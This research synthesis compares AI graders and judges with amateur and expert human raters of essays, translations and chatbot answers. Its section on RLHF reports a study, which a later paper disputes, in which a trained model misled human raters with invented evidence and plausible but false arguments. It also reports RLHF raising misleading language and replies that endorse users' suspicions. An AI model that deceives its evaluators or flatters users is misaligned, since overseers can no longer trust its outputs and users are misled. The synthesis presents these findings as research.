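*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a research synthesis, found that agreement between AI essay graders and human markers varies widely from study to study. Some of this variation comes from the AI graders and some from the markers. How well a study can separate the two depends on who the markers were, how many marked each essay, and whether they worked independently of the AI grader.

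### Novices and experts with an AI grader's help

Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, tested whether an AI grader could help people mark English essays by Chinese secondary-school students. The novices were ten trainee teachers who had never graded, and the experts were five experienced English teachers. Everyone marked the same 50 essays with a standard scoring guide. They then saw the AI grader's score, confidence and explanation, and could change their marks. The researchers compared all the marks with those the essays had received in a school exam.

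| Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) with the exam marks | Alone | After seeing the AI grader's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | .53 | .66 |
| Experts | .71 | .77 |
| AI grader | .73 | – |

The novices' improvement was statistically significant, but the experts' was not. On the essays about which the AI grader was least confident, agreement was lower, at .57 for novices, .68 for experts and .55 for the AI grader's more detailed marking mode.

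Xiao and colleagues concluded that the AI grader raised novices to expert level, because the novices' .66 with its help did not differ significantly from the experts' .71 without it. But with only ten novices and five experts, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The novices would also have come closer to the exam marks by copying the AI grader, which reached .73.

Experienced English teachers gave the exam marks used as the benchmark, but Xiao and colleagues did not know how many teachers took part or how well they agreed with one another. The AI grader was trained on other essays from the same dataset, so it may have picked up the teachers' habits as well as their skill. If the teachers were too generous to essays with elaborate vocabulary, the AI grader probably was too, and its advice would have moved the novices' marks closer to the benchmark without making them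 more accurate.

Nobody marked the essays a second time without help, so some of the improvement may have come from reading them again. The first marks are still useful evidence about novices and experts, because both groups gave them before seeing the AI grader's marks.

The second set cannot serve as an independent check on the same AI grader. Suppose two markers' scores correlate at .50 with each other and with the AI grader's, and all three sets of scores have the same spread. If each marker then moves every score halfway towards the AI grader's, each marker's correlation with the AI grader rises to .87 and the correlation between the two markers rises to .83, even if the AI grader is wrong. Xiao and colleagues found that the experts' marks became more alike after they had seen the AI grader's. They took this as a sign of greater consistency, but giving several people the same advice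 would tend to make their marks more alike anyway.

### Classmates and an instructor

In *Who Is the Most Accurate Evaluator?*, Usher and Faraon compared ChatGPT with two kinds of human marker, students and their instructor. In a university course on measurement and evaluation, 184 students worked in groups of three or four to design a questionnaire. Each student then graded two classmates' projects anonymously, using a detailed scoring guide. The students also had ChatGPT grade the projects, using the same guide and instructions from their instructor. The instructor graded the projects as well.

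The classmates' grades correlated at .48 with the instructor's, while ChatGPT's correlated at only .24 with the instructor's and .05 with the classmates'. ChatGPT's agreement with human markers therefore looks weak when the instructor is the benchmark and almost absent when the classmates are. ChatGPT also gave higher grades, averaging 91.5 out of 100, compared with 85.6 for the classmates and 83.1 for the instructor.

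Among projects the instructor graded low, ChatGPT's grades were unrelated to the instructor's (−.06), while the classmates' grades were related to them (.51). Among the best projects, ChatGPT agreed with the instructor slightly more than the classmates did (.40 and .30). These figures are less certain than a sample of 184 students would imply, because the students worked in groups of three or four, which would have produced only about 46 to 61 projects. The benchmark grades also came from one instructor, who had taught the course, so the classmates may have learned that instructor's preferences in class.

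The earlier *Grading Massive Open Online Courses Using Large Language Models* (2024) found the opposite order. In three online astronomy courses, including one on the history and philosophy of the subject, GPT-4's grades were closer to the instructors' than fellow students' grades were. GPT-4 had been given the instructors' answers and scoring guides. A model answer may help more with a question about astronomy than with an open-ended group project, but the two studies also differed in their courses, students and instructors.

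*Using Large Language Models for Automated Grading of Student Writing about Science* (2024) reports that GPT-4's grades did not differ significantly from an instructor's when the model had an example answer and a scoring guide. This kind of result can hide large errors on individual pieces, because grades that are too high and too low can cancel out in an average.

### Teachers' marks for content and language

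A single overall mark can hide differences in how well an AI grader judges each quality. In *Can AI grade your essays?*, Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues (2025) therefore asked 37 teachers in Germany to rate 20 stories by pupils in Years 7 and 8, both overall and on nine criteria. Three to seven teachers rated each story on a six-point scale. The researchers averaged these ratings and compared them with scores from five language models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1-preview, LLaMA 3-70B and Mixtral 8x7B.

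The two openly available models, LLaMA and Mixtral, were so inconsistent when they marked the same story again that their average scores were of little use. OpenAI's o1-preview came closest to the teachers overall, with a correlation of .74. Its scores agreed well with theirs on spelling but poorly on how effectively the introduction built suspense.

| Criterion | Correlation between o1-preview and teachers | Teachers' average | o1-preview's average |
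|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and punctuation | .81 | 3.43 | 2.91 |
| Direct speech and inner monologue | .81 | 3.71 | 4.42 |
| Logic of the plot | .61 | 3.93 | 5.19 |
| Main part | .47 | 3.77 | 4.78 |
| Introduction | .13 | 3.85 | 4.87 |
| Overall | .74 | 3.65 | 4.41 |

The division between language and content was not absolute, since the correlations for two content criteria, the headline and the conclusion, were about .70. But both o1-preview and GPT-4 gave significantly higher marks than the teachers for the headline, introduction, main part and plot, while their spelling marks did not differ significantly from the teachers'. Spelling also counted for more in the AI graders' overall judgements, correlating with the overall mark at .89 for both models and .61 for the teachers.

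The teachers came from different schools and levels of education. Seßler and colleagues criticise an earlier study for not reporting its raters' backgrounds, but they do not say how long their own teachers had taught or how well these teachers agreed. The low correlation on introductions may therefore mean that the AI grader judged them badly, or that the teachers had different ideas of a good introduction. If the teachers' average ratings of introductions had a reliability of .30, even an AI grader with a true correlation of .80 would have an observed correlation of only .44.

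Each teacher was asked to rate only three stories, so a story's average also depended on whether it went to severe or lenient teachers. With 20 stories, the overall correlation of .74 is compatible with a true value from about .45 to .89. The study gives good reason to check an AI grader's marks for content separately from its marks for language, but it cannot show how an AI grader compares with teachers with a particular level of experience.

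### A second trained marker

When two qualified people mark the same essays independently, researchers can compare an AI grader with a realistic alternative. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) had two certified raters for the AP Chinese exam score 30 emails written by college students. The raters' QWK with each other was .87. GPT-4o reached .86 with the first rater and .90 with the second, while Gemini 1.5 reached .44 and .46.

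The first rater had also prepared the AI graders, partly with examples the rater had scored, so the .86 is not fully independent evidence. The .90 is more convincing because the second rater had no such role. Even when the AI graders gave the same score as the first rater, they did not necessarily give the same reasons. Their written explanations generally resembled the first rater's more closely when the two scores differed by one point than when they were identical.

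Sunkavalli used far more essays, 2,377 in total. Twelve AI graders marked 977 Brazilian practice essays. One model then became unavailable, so 11 marked the other 1,400, which were English essays from a public dataset. Two trained markers had independently scored each English essay.

The two trained markers' averages differed by at most 1% of the score range on each of the four tasks, while those of the harshest and most lenient AI graders differed by 15–33%. A range across 11 graders will naturally be wider than a gap between two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The AI graders' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained markers'. Every AI grader gave lower marks on average than the trained markers on every task.

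Sunkavalli then asked whether any AI grader was as accurate as a second trained marker. The measure was root-mean-square error, the typical difference between two sets of scores, with large differences given extra weight.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 7 | Task 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two trained markers | 0.63 | 0.52 | 1.88 | 2.74 |
| Best AI grader | 0.85 | 0.69 | 3.54 | 2.63 |

Even the best of 11 AI graders did worse than the second human marker on three of the four tasks. This gap could seriously affect pupils. On task 1, Sunkavalli set a hypothetical pass mark of 4 out of 6 and treated one trained marker's decisions as correct. The other trained marker wrongly failed 4% of all the essays, while the AI graders, without adjustment, wrongly failed between 11% and 86%, with a median of 66%.

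Sunkavalli describes the markers behind these figures as trained but gives no details of their teaching or marking experience. The figures also depend on the wording of the instructions. When Sunkavalli reworded the English scoring guide, the order of the AI graders from harshest to most lenient changed considerably.

#### What the Brazilian essays can still show

The markers from the essay-correction websites remain unidentified, but this does not affect comparisons of the AI graders with themselves or with one another. In these comparisons, the harshest and most lenient AI graders differed by 219 points, and updating Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average mark on the same essays by 133 points. Having the same AI grader mark an essay several times made its score more stable, but this does not make the score more accurate.

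Other results depend on the human marks, so any errors in those marks affect them too. The harshest AI grader averaged 189 points below the websites' marks, and the most lenient averaged 30 points above. If the websites were generous to their users, the harshest AI grader may have been less harsh than it looks. The correlations of .47 to .56 are also hard to interpret as measures of accuracy, because inconsistent human marks would have lowered them by an unknown amount.

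The same problem affects attempts to correct an AI grader's severity. Sunkavalli adjusted each AI grader so that its average matched the human average on 100 Brazilian essays. With a pass mark of 600, this reduced the share of essays that one severe AI grader failed but the websites passed from 56% to 10%. It also raised the share that the grader passed but the websites failed from 1% to 16%. The adjustment makes an AI grader about as severe as the people who marked the 100 essays, so a school using it would first need to decide whose severity to copy.

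#### Do AI graders flatter weak essays?

On the Brazilian essays, the AI graders' marks were on average 62 points higher than the human marks for the weakest fifth and 216 points lower for the strongest fifth. This pattern could reflect centrality, but random error in the human marks would also produce it, through regression to the mean. The essays with the lowest human marks include some whose markers happened to be too harsh, and an accurate AI grader would give those essays higher marks.

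The English essays allowed a better test. Sunkavalli grouped them by the first marker's scores, then compared the AI graders' scores with those of the second marker, whose random errors had not affected the grouping. The AI graders still favoured weak essays over strong ones on two tasks. They did not on a third, and on the fourth they favoured strong essays over weak ones. This test requires at least two human marks for each essay.

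### One mark for each university assignment

Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, collected 761 psychology assignments from the University of Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan University and the University of Nottingham, which university staff had marked as part of students' degrees. In March 2026, the researchers had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark the same work. They used 153 assignments to choose among 27 versions of the instructions for each model, then tested the chosen versions on the other 608.

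| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments in the test | 106 | 138 | 364 |
| Best QWK | .62 | .42 | .35 |
| Best single model's rank correlation | .67 | .46 | .43 |
| Average error of the three models' combined mark, out of 100 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 8.3 |

No model was best at every university. GPT-5.4 agreed most with the markers at Cambridge and least at Manchester Met, so a university that relied on Cambridge's results to choose an AI grader could end up with one that agrees poorly with its own markers. The best instructions differed between models. Giving the models a university's full marking criteria helped none of them and made Gemini's marks less accurate by an average of 1.26 points.

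The reason agreement was so much lower at Manchester Met is less clear. Marks there were more spread out, which gave the models more very good and very bad work to misjudge, but Corsi and colleagues calculate that this explains only about an eighth of the difference in average error between Manchester Met and Cambridge. The assignments may have been harder for the models to judge. The staff at Manchester Met may also have differed more in severity or marked less consistently, which would lower agreement with any AI grader. Second marks on a sample from each university would have helped distinguish these explanations.

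#### Human agreement from older studies

Each assignment had a single moderated mark, meaning one that had been through the university's checks, so the researchers could not calculate how well two markers at these universities would have agreed. They relied on older studies instead. In one from 1997, correlations between first and second markers on compulsory psychology units ranged from .47 to .93. Corsi and colleagues note that the best rank correlation at Cambridge, .67, falls within this range, while those at the other two universities fall near or below its lower end.

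These older figures are correlations, so they are not comparable with the QWK values of .62, .42 and .35, because QWK, unlike correlation, falls when two sets of marks differ in average or spread. Their range is also too wide to show how the AI grader compares with a second marker. If two Cambridge markers would have correlated at .47, the AI grader's .67 is better than a second marker's result, and correcting for the markers' random error gives a correlation of about .98 with the true scores. If they would have correlated at .93, the AI grader is much worse than a second marker, and the corrected figure is about .70. Under the same two assumptions, the corrected figures for Manchester Met are about .63 and .45.

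The real values could lie outside this range. Markers in the 1997 study agreed less on optional units, sometimes no better than chance. But moderation may have made the marks in the new study more reliable than those of a single marker in 1997.

#### Errors that the models share

Averaging the three models' marks did not reliably improve on the best single model, which Corsi and colleagues attribute to shared errors. The models' marks were all above the human mark, or all below it, on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. The errors remained strongly correlated, at .74 to .78, after the researchers controlled for the human mark. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) similarly found that AI graders of graduate students' academic English almost always agreed more with one another than with people.

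But an "error" in the university study is any difference from one human mark. If a marker gives an assignment 55 when it deserves 65, three accurate AI graders will all appear to be wrong by the same 10 points. Controlling for the human mark does not remove this effect. Suppose the human marks have a reliability of .50, and three AI graders follow the true scores with small, independent errors (a variance 15% as large as that of the true scores). Their apparent errors would still correlate at .77 after this adjustment.

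This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. At Manchester Met, the models agreed closely with one another but little with the staff. If the models shared no errors, the reliability of the staff's marks would have to be below about .25 to produce this pattern, much lower than in the older studies of compulsory units. Agreement among AI graders is therefore poor evidence that they are right, but the study does not show how much of their shared disagreement with the markers came from the models' errors.

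The same uncertainty affects the finding that the models compressed marks towards the middle. When two assignments' human marks differed by 10 points, the models' marks differed by 2.5 to 3 points. If the human marks had a reliability of .50, even a perfect AI grader would show a difference of only 5 points. The remaining shortfall is probably due partly to real compression, as it was on two of Sunkavalli's English tasks, and partly to the models' other errors.

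Measures of language, such as vocabulary and sentence complexity, together with the university, explained 32–37% of the variance in each model's marks but 11% of the variance in the staff's marks. This difference is harder to attribute to inconsistent marking. If half of the variance in the staff's marks was random error, these measures would explain about 22% of the rest, which is still less than for the models. Complex sentences went with higher marks from the models but not from the staff. This fits what Seßler and colleagues found about spelling, although their study used older models and much younger writers.

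### Varying the markers as well as the models

These comparisons show that AI graders can differ greatly from one another in severity, and that their agreement with people depends on the model, the instructions and the work being graded. The AI graders were not consistently harsh or lenient. ChatGPT was lenient with the student projects and o1-preview with the German stories, while all 11 of Sunkavalli's AI graders were harsher than the trained markers of the English essays.

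These studies provide much less evidence about whether an AI grader marks like an amateur or an expert. Seßler, Sunkavalli and Corsi and their colleagues each varied the AI grader but used human marks from one broad kind of marker. Usher and Faraon used two kinds of marker, but only one instructor. Xiao and colleagues used several novices and several experts, but compared both groups with earlier exam marks that the AI grader had learned to predict.

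A more informative experiment would have several markers of each kind score the same scripts before anyone saw the AI grader's marks. Researchers could recruit history graduates and graduates in other subjects, train half of each group on the scoring guide, and compare the AI grader with all four groups. Comparing crowd workers with examiners would not show whether subject knowledge, experience or training mattered, because the two groups differ in all three.

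If the AI grader agreed more with the trained markers, whatever their degree, it would probably be applying the guide much as they did. If it agreed more with the historians, trained or not, its marks would seem to reflect some of their judgement about history. Because trained markers may be more consistent, the researchers would need enough markers in each group to correct for differences in reliability. No results for AI graders on student work come from such an experiment, although exam boards ran similar ones with human markers years ago.

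## Amateur and expert ratings of AI-written answers

Researchers have compared amateur and expert raters more directly on answers written by language models than on student essays marked by AI graders. The comparison also matters more for these answers, because amateurs can't rely on the quality of the prose, which helps them rank learners' essays. Language models write fluently whether or not the content is correct.

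Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. One answer is warm and well organised, and says over four paragraphs that ibuprofen is fine with food. The other says in two sentences that the combination raises the risk of bleeding and that the person should ask a pharmacist about alternatives. Any rater can see that the first answer is longer, friendlier and more confident, but a rater would have to know about the interaction, or look it up, to see that the answer is dangerous.

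*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites earlier research in which people overlooked subtle errors and approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or flattering. A rater can notice assertiveness, length and flattery without knowing the subject. If an AI grader also rewards these features, its agreement with amateurs will be high because of a shared bias rather than accurate grading.

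### Professional translators and claims of human parity

This problem appeared early in machine translation. In 2018, researchers at Microsoft announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Bilingual crowd workers had scored the translations one sentence at a time, and scores for the human and machine versions did not differ significantly.

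In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators whether a human or a machine translation conveyed the meaning more faithfully. Excluding ties, the translators chose the human version in 104 of 178 comparisons when they saw whole articles and in 86 of 189 when they saw single sentences. The single-sentence result is not significantly different from an even split.

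So professionals who worked under the same restriction as the crowd workers reached much the same conclusion. Even an expert can't detect some errors from a single sentence. In one article, the machine translated an app's name in three different ways, and each sentence looked acceptable by itself.

*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) compared raters with different qualifications under the same conditions. Two professional translators and three bilingual language technology researchers without translation qualifications ranked translations of each sentence, and could see the sentences before and after it. In scores calculated from these rankings, the human translation of texts originally written in Chinese led Microsoft's by 1.05 points among the professionals and 0.38 among the researchers. The lead was statistically significant only among the professionals.

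The professionals also agreed with each other more than the non-experts did, with a kappa of .254 versus .130, though both figures are low and the professionals' figure comes from a single pair. Another problem was that about half of the Chinese sentences in the original evaluation had themselves been translated from English, which probably made them easier to translate. On those sentences, the human translation had no significant advantage over the machine translation.

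A larger study more clearly separated the effect of the raters from that of the rating method. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers and professional translators rate translations from a 2020 competition on the same seven-point scale. Other professionals marked every error in each sentence and classified it as major, minor or neutral, with a typical major error counting five times as much as a minor one. Each set contained ten translations, some by people.

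| Raters and method | Rank of the two human translations, Chinese to English | Rank of the three human translations, English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Original competition | 9th of 9 (only one was rated) | 1st, 4th and 10th |
| Crowd workers, seven-point scale | 2nd and 7th | 1st, 2nd and 5th |
| Professionals, seven-point scale | 1st and 2nd | 1st, 2nd and 3rd |
| Professionals marking errors | 1st and 2nd | 1st, 2nd and 3rd |

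The two middle rows are the most useful because they share the same scale. The professionals also told the translations apart more clearly. For English to German, their average scores ranged from 3.32 to 5.16, while the crowd workers' ranged only from 4.85 to 5.31. The comparison is imperfect because three professionals but only one crowd worker rated each sentence, but each average covered more than a thousand sentences, so random error is unlikely to explain why the crowd ranked human translations so low.

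The crowd workers may have missed the quality of one German translation, which linguists had made by paraphrasing an existing translation as much as they could. The crowd workers ranked it below two machine translations, while the professionals ranked it above all the machine translations. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the original.

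The choice of raters also changed how good automatic scoring appeared to be. For English to German machine translations, automatic metrics correlated on average .54 with the original competition's ratings and .88 with the professionals' error marking. Many metrics agreed with the professionals better than the competition's own raters did, so developers who used the competition ratings as their benchmark would have underestimated their best metrics. The two benchmarks differed in method as well as raters, and a mixture of researchers and translators had provided the original German ratings, so crowd workers don't explain all of the difference.

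The translation systems in these studies are now obsolete, and the results don't show how today's models compare with translators. The problem with the raters has probably become harder, because better translations contain fewer obvious errors.

### When models learn from the ratings

Developers also use human ratings to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. If raters give high ratings to confident errors, the trained model may make more of them.

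Wen and colleagues tested this by having a language model answer questions about long passages, arguing for its answers, and write computer programs. They compared people's verdicts on the model's work before and after RLHF. For the reading task, they recruited 35 people through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. These raters had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. For the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

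The reading task had two versions. In one, the training used ratings from people who had judged similar answers without a time limit. In the other, it used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two models' answers.

| | Reading, task-specific ratings | Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of answers that raters approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
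| Raters' wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | 42.9% and 58.5% | 40.8% and 48.2% | 31.3% and 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after RLHF | 41.0% and 65.1% | 46.7% and 70.2% | Up 18.3 points |

The answers themselves barely became more accurate. In the first version of the reading task, the raters ended up doing worse than chance. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but untrue.

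The raters were programmers who knew the language and could run their own tests, but they wrote only about 2.4 simple tests per program, whereas the full check used 34 on average. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. Passing these tests correlated at .59 with the raters' verdicts, while actual correctness correlated at only .49. Knowing how to program was not enough to find the remaining errors in so little time.

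In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this result. They examined the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. After correcting one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They consider the bugs serious enough to threaten the conclusions, but describe their own evidence on what happens without the bugs as partial. Wen and colleagues' experiment thus shows that people can become worse at judging a model trained in this way, but it is doubtful how often ordinary training has that effect.

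*Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a similar conflict between ratings and honesty. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers got the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. On the Marketplace test set, the model also produced more of all four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression).

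### Dietitians, psychologists and lay users

AI graders may agree with amateurs more than with experts. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 25 questions on diet and 25 on mental health. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 both answered every question. Ten registered dietitians chose the better answers on diet, and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answers on mental health. Ten lay users recruited through Prolific did the same for each subject. GPT-4 served as the AI grader, first with ordinary instructions and then with instructions to act as an expert in the field.

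| Agreement on which answer was better | Diet | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Experts with the AI grader, ordinary instructions | 64% | 60% |
| Experts with the AI grader, expert instructions | 68% | 64% |
| Lay users with the AI grader, ordinary instructions | 80% | 80% |
| Lay users with the AI grader, expert instructions | 76% | 76% |

The AI grader agreed with the experts more often than it would have by chance (50%), but less often than the experts agreed with one another. The dietitians agreed with the AI grader 68% of the time, 18 points above chance, and with one another 75% of the time, 25 points above chance. For the psychologists, the figures were 14 and 22 points above chance.

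Szymanski and colleagues report a highly significant difference between lay users and experts, but it may be less certain than that. Every agreement rate with the AI grader is a multiple of 4%, as one would expect if the researchers had merged each group's choices into one verdict on each of the 25 questions. In that case, with ordinary instructions, the AI grader agreed with the lay users on 20 diet questions and with the dietitians on 16. A gap of four questions could easily be due to chance, although the gap in mental health was in the same direction. The improvement from telling the AI grader to act as an expert would be one question in each field.

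The raters' explanations help show why they disagreed. Dietitians objected to misleading statements about carbohydrates and to advice that played down the dangers of a ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes. A psychologist called one answer harmful because it suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often did not mention such problems, and it praised details in the answers.

The AI grader, GPT-4, also judged clarity differently from the experts. It tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts preferred simple language and worried that too much information might overwhelm a client. When the researchers told GPT-4 to act as a psychologist, its agreement with the real psychologists on clarity fell from 70% to 40%. The instruction may have made it favour technical answers that these psychologists would not have given a client.

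Szymanski and colleagues suggest that AI graders agree with lay users because developers train language models mostly on lay people's ratings. This is plausible, but the study did not vary the training data. Lay users and GPT-4 might also agree because both respond to features that are easy to see, wherever GPT-4's preferences come from.

### The same pattern across many tasks

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences on a larger scale. They assembled JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human ratings of conversations, translations, summaries, reasoning and other material, and had 11 language models rate the same items. On tasks with graded scores, every model's ratings correlated better with those of non-experts than with those of experts. The researchers speculate that non-experts may rely on surface features that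 also influence language models, while experts apply stricter criteria.

The main difficulty is that the experts and non-experts mostly rated different things. GPT-4o's correlations were .66 and .69 with non-experts who judged how plausible a reply was in a conversation. Its correlations with professional or semi-professional raters of translations from 2023 were only .22 and .17, but its correlation with experts who judged solutions to school mathematics problems was .82. The type of work clearly matters a lot, and an average over many datasets cannot separate its effect from that of expertise.

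In one dataset that comes closer to a fair comparison, experts and crowd workers both judged whether a chatbot's replies in the same 350 conversations were safe. GPT-4o's kappa was −.20 with the experts and −.22 with the crowd workers, and Gemini 1.5's was −.03 and −.02. The models agreed with neither group, and the raters' expertise made almost no difference. Safety guardrails made some models refuse to give a rating, which may have contributed to the poor results.

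JUDGE-BENCH also found that every model agreed better with people when rating language written by humans than when rating the output of other models. An AI grader that has passed a test on student essays would therefore need another test before it rated chatbot answers.

### Emotional support that feels helpful

Some faults in an answer are hard to spot, even when spotting them takes no medical or technical knowledge. For example, a user might write that a colleague left them off an email and must be trying to get them fired. One reply might say that this sounds painful and that the colleague is clearly working against them. Another might offer the same sympathy but ask whether the colleague simply forgot. Both replies are kind, but the first treats the user's suspicion as a fact.

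Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied this difference in replies to real posts from the discussion site Reddit, whose writers were venting or asking for advice. GPT-5.6 wrote three replies to each of nearly 3,000 posts: one with no special instructions, one as a close friend and one as a licensed therapist. Two AI graders, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, then scored nine kinds of behaviour, which statistical analysis sorted into three groups:

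- Soothing, such as acknowledging the person's feelings or affirming their worth.
- Reframing, such as offering another interpretation or gently questioning a moral judgement.
- Endorsement, mainly agreeing with the person's account of what caused the problem or who was to blame.

The AI graders rated both the friend and therapist replies as more soothing than the ordinary ones. They rated the friend replies as containing more endorsement and less reframing, and the therapist replies as the opposite. The researchers then checked these scores against people's judgements. Two trained raters from a university counselling programme independently assessed 60 replies. Ninety-four lay raters from Prolific assessed those 60 and 30 others, with about three raters per reply.

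| | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained raters with each other | .80 | .69 | .40 |
| Qwen with the trained raters' average | .67 | .71 | .63 |
| Claude with the trained raters' average | .72 | .65 | .65 |
| Lay raters' average with the trained raters' average | .53 | .51 | .41 |
| Reliability of one lay rater | .29 | .27 | .08 |
| Cases confirmed by both trained raters that the lay majority caught | 86% | 67% | 60% |
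| Cases both trained raters considered absent that the lay majority also considered absent | 59% | 80% | 86% |

The first four rows show quadratic weighted kappas. Lay raters did worst on endorsement, identifying 18 of the 30 cases where both trained raters found it. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 42% to 75%. Their main error was missing endorsement, since they seldom reported it where the trained raters saw none.

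It is less clear whether more lay raters would have solved the problem. If each of them independently noticed a given case 57% of the time, a majority of three would catch 60% of cases and a majority of 25 would catch about 76%. But if nearly all lay people miss some kinds of endorsement, hiring more of them would achieve little. Individual lay raters were so inconsistent that random error probably caused some of their misses.

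The lay raters also rated the replies' helpfulness from 0 to 4. The averages were 2.73 for the ordinary replies, 2.87 for the friend replies and 2.78 for the therapist replies, and they did not differ significantly. A developer who looked only at helpfulness would therefore miss that the friend replies were more likely to confirm people's suspicions.

#### How good were the trained raters?

The AI graders agreed with the trained raters more than the lay raters did, but the trained raters' agreement with each other on endorsement was only .40, with a wide uncertainty range of .04 to .64. Chi and colleagues warn against concluding that the AI graders outperformed the trained raters, because the AI graders' figures compare them with an average of two people's ratings.

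We can roughly adjust for this by treating the kappas as correlations. If two people's ratings correlate at .40, and an AI grader's ratings correlate at .64 with their average, the AI grader's correlation with each person is about .54. That is still higher than the .40 between the two people, but the difference is well within the range of uncertainty. For soothing and reframing, the same adjustment puts the AI graders at about .60 to .68, below the trained raters' .80 and .69. The results suggest that an AI grader was somewhat worse than a second trained rater on these two easier behaviours, but they don't establish which was better on endorsement.

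Two design choices also affect the figures. The researchers deliberately included many replies that Qwen had scored very high or very low for endorsement, and this wider range tends to raise agreement. They also counted a case as confirmed only if both trained raters had marked it, so the 60% is the share of fairly clear cases that lay raters caught. The lay raters' accuracy on the many cases where the trained raters disagreed is unknown, because nobody can say which trained rater was right.

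Endorsement is not always a fault, since a person who has been treated unfairly may reasonably want someone to agree. The trained raters scored whether a reply took the person's side, but deciding whether it should have also requires judging the situation. The study also did not measure whether endorsement made anyone feel worse later.

### Trained writers and readers of AI fiction

For fiction, the gap between amateur and expert ratings can change with the AI system. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had AI models and writers from creative-writing programmes produce short passages in the style of well-known authors. Trained writers and lay readers then compared the passages without knowing who had written them.

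When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the trained writers strongly preferred the human passages for both style and writing quality, while lay readers had mixed preferences. After the researchers trained a model on each author's complete works, the trained writers preferred the AI passages on both criteria, and lay readers' preferences also shifted toward the AI passages.

The experts seem to have noticed faults that mattered less to lay readers, such as clichés, and changed their preference once those faults were gone. Their initial verdict therefore did not reflect a fixed objection to AI writing. With only lay readers, the study would have missed much of the first model's weakness. If it had stopped after the first experiment, it would have given a misleading picture of what AI fiction could achieve, even with expert judges.

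As with the students' poems and stories, these preferences do not show that either group was wrong, because whose opinion matters depends on what the writing is for.

### Where experts disagree

Expert ratings can be a poor benchmark too, especially for ambiguous work. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that attentive people without specialist knowledge can sometimes match experts. However, the study used political text rather than AI answers, and raters classified passages, for example by whether they concerned fiscal policy, rather than judging their quality. The three researchers, all doctoral students with training in political science, labelled texts from 14 published studies. Thirteen language models and 165 crowd workers used the same written instructions.

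For two of the studies, five specialists with doctorates and relevant research experience also labelled 20 texts each. Half were texts on which the AI models agreed most, and half were texts on which they were most divided.

| Share of identical labels | Texts on which AI models agreed | Texts that divided AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with one another | 93% | 60% |
| Doctoral students with one another | 93% | 60% |
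| Specialists with doctoral students | 90% | 56% |
| Specialists with AI models | 90% | 56% |
| Specialists with crowd workers | 68% | 66% |

The students agreed with the specialists almost as well as the specialists agreed with each other. On the difficult texts, the specialists agreed only 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from two people choosing at random between two equally common labels. When an AI grader disagrees with an expert on such a text, it makes little sense to assume the AI grader is wrong.

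The comparison used only ten texts of each kind from each study. The students were also not typical amateurs, because they knew the discipline, had written the study's instructions and had a strong interest in doing the task carefully. Crowd workers given the same instructions agreed with the specialists on only 68% of the texts that were easy for the AI models. The experiment therefore suggests only that specialist knowledge added little for people who already had a good general education in the field.

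Better instructions helped more than specialist knowledge seemed to. On one task, agreement among the three students (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from .27 to .64 after they added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases to the instructions. Most of the recent AI models also agreed with the students more, but two of the weaker models did worse with the longer instructions.

A fault such as the one in the warfarin example differs from an ambiguous political text because pharmacists can be expected to agree about it, and an amateur will not see it even when reading the answer attentively. Attention and clear instructions can replace expertise only when the text or the instructions contain the information needed for the judgement.

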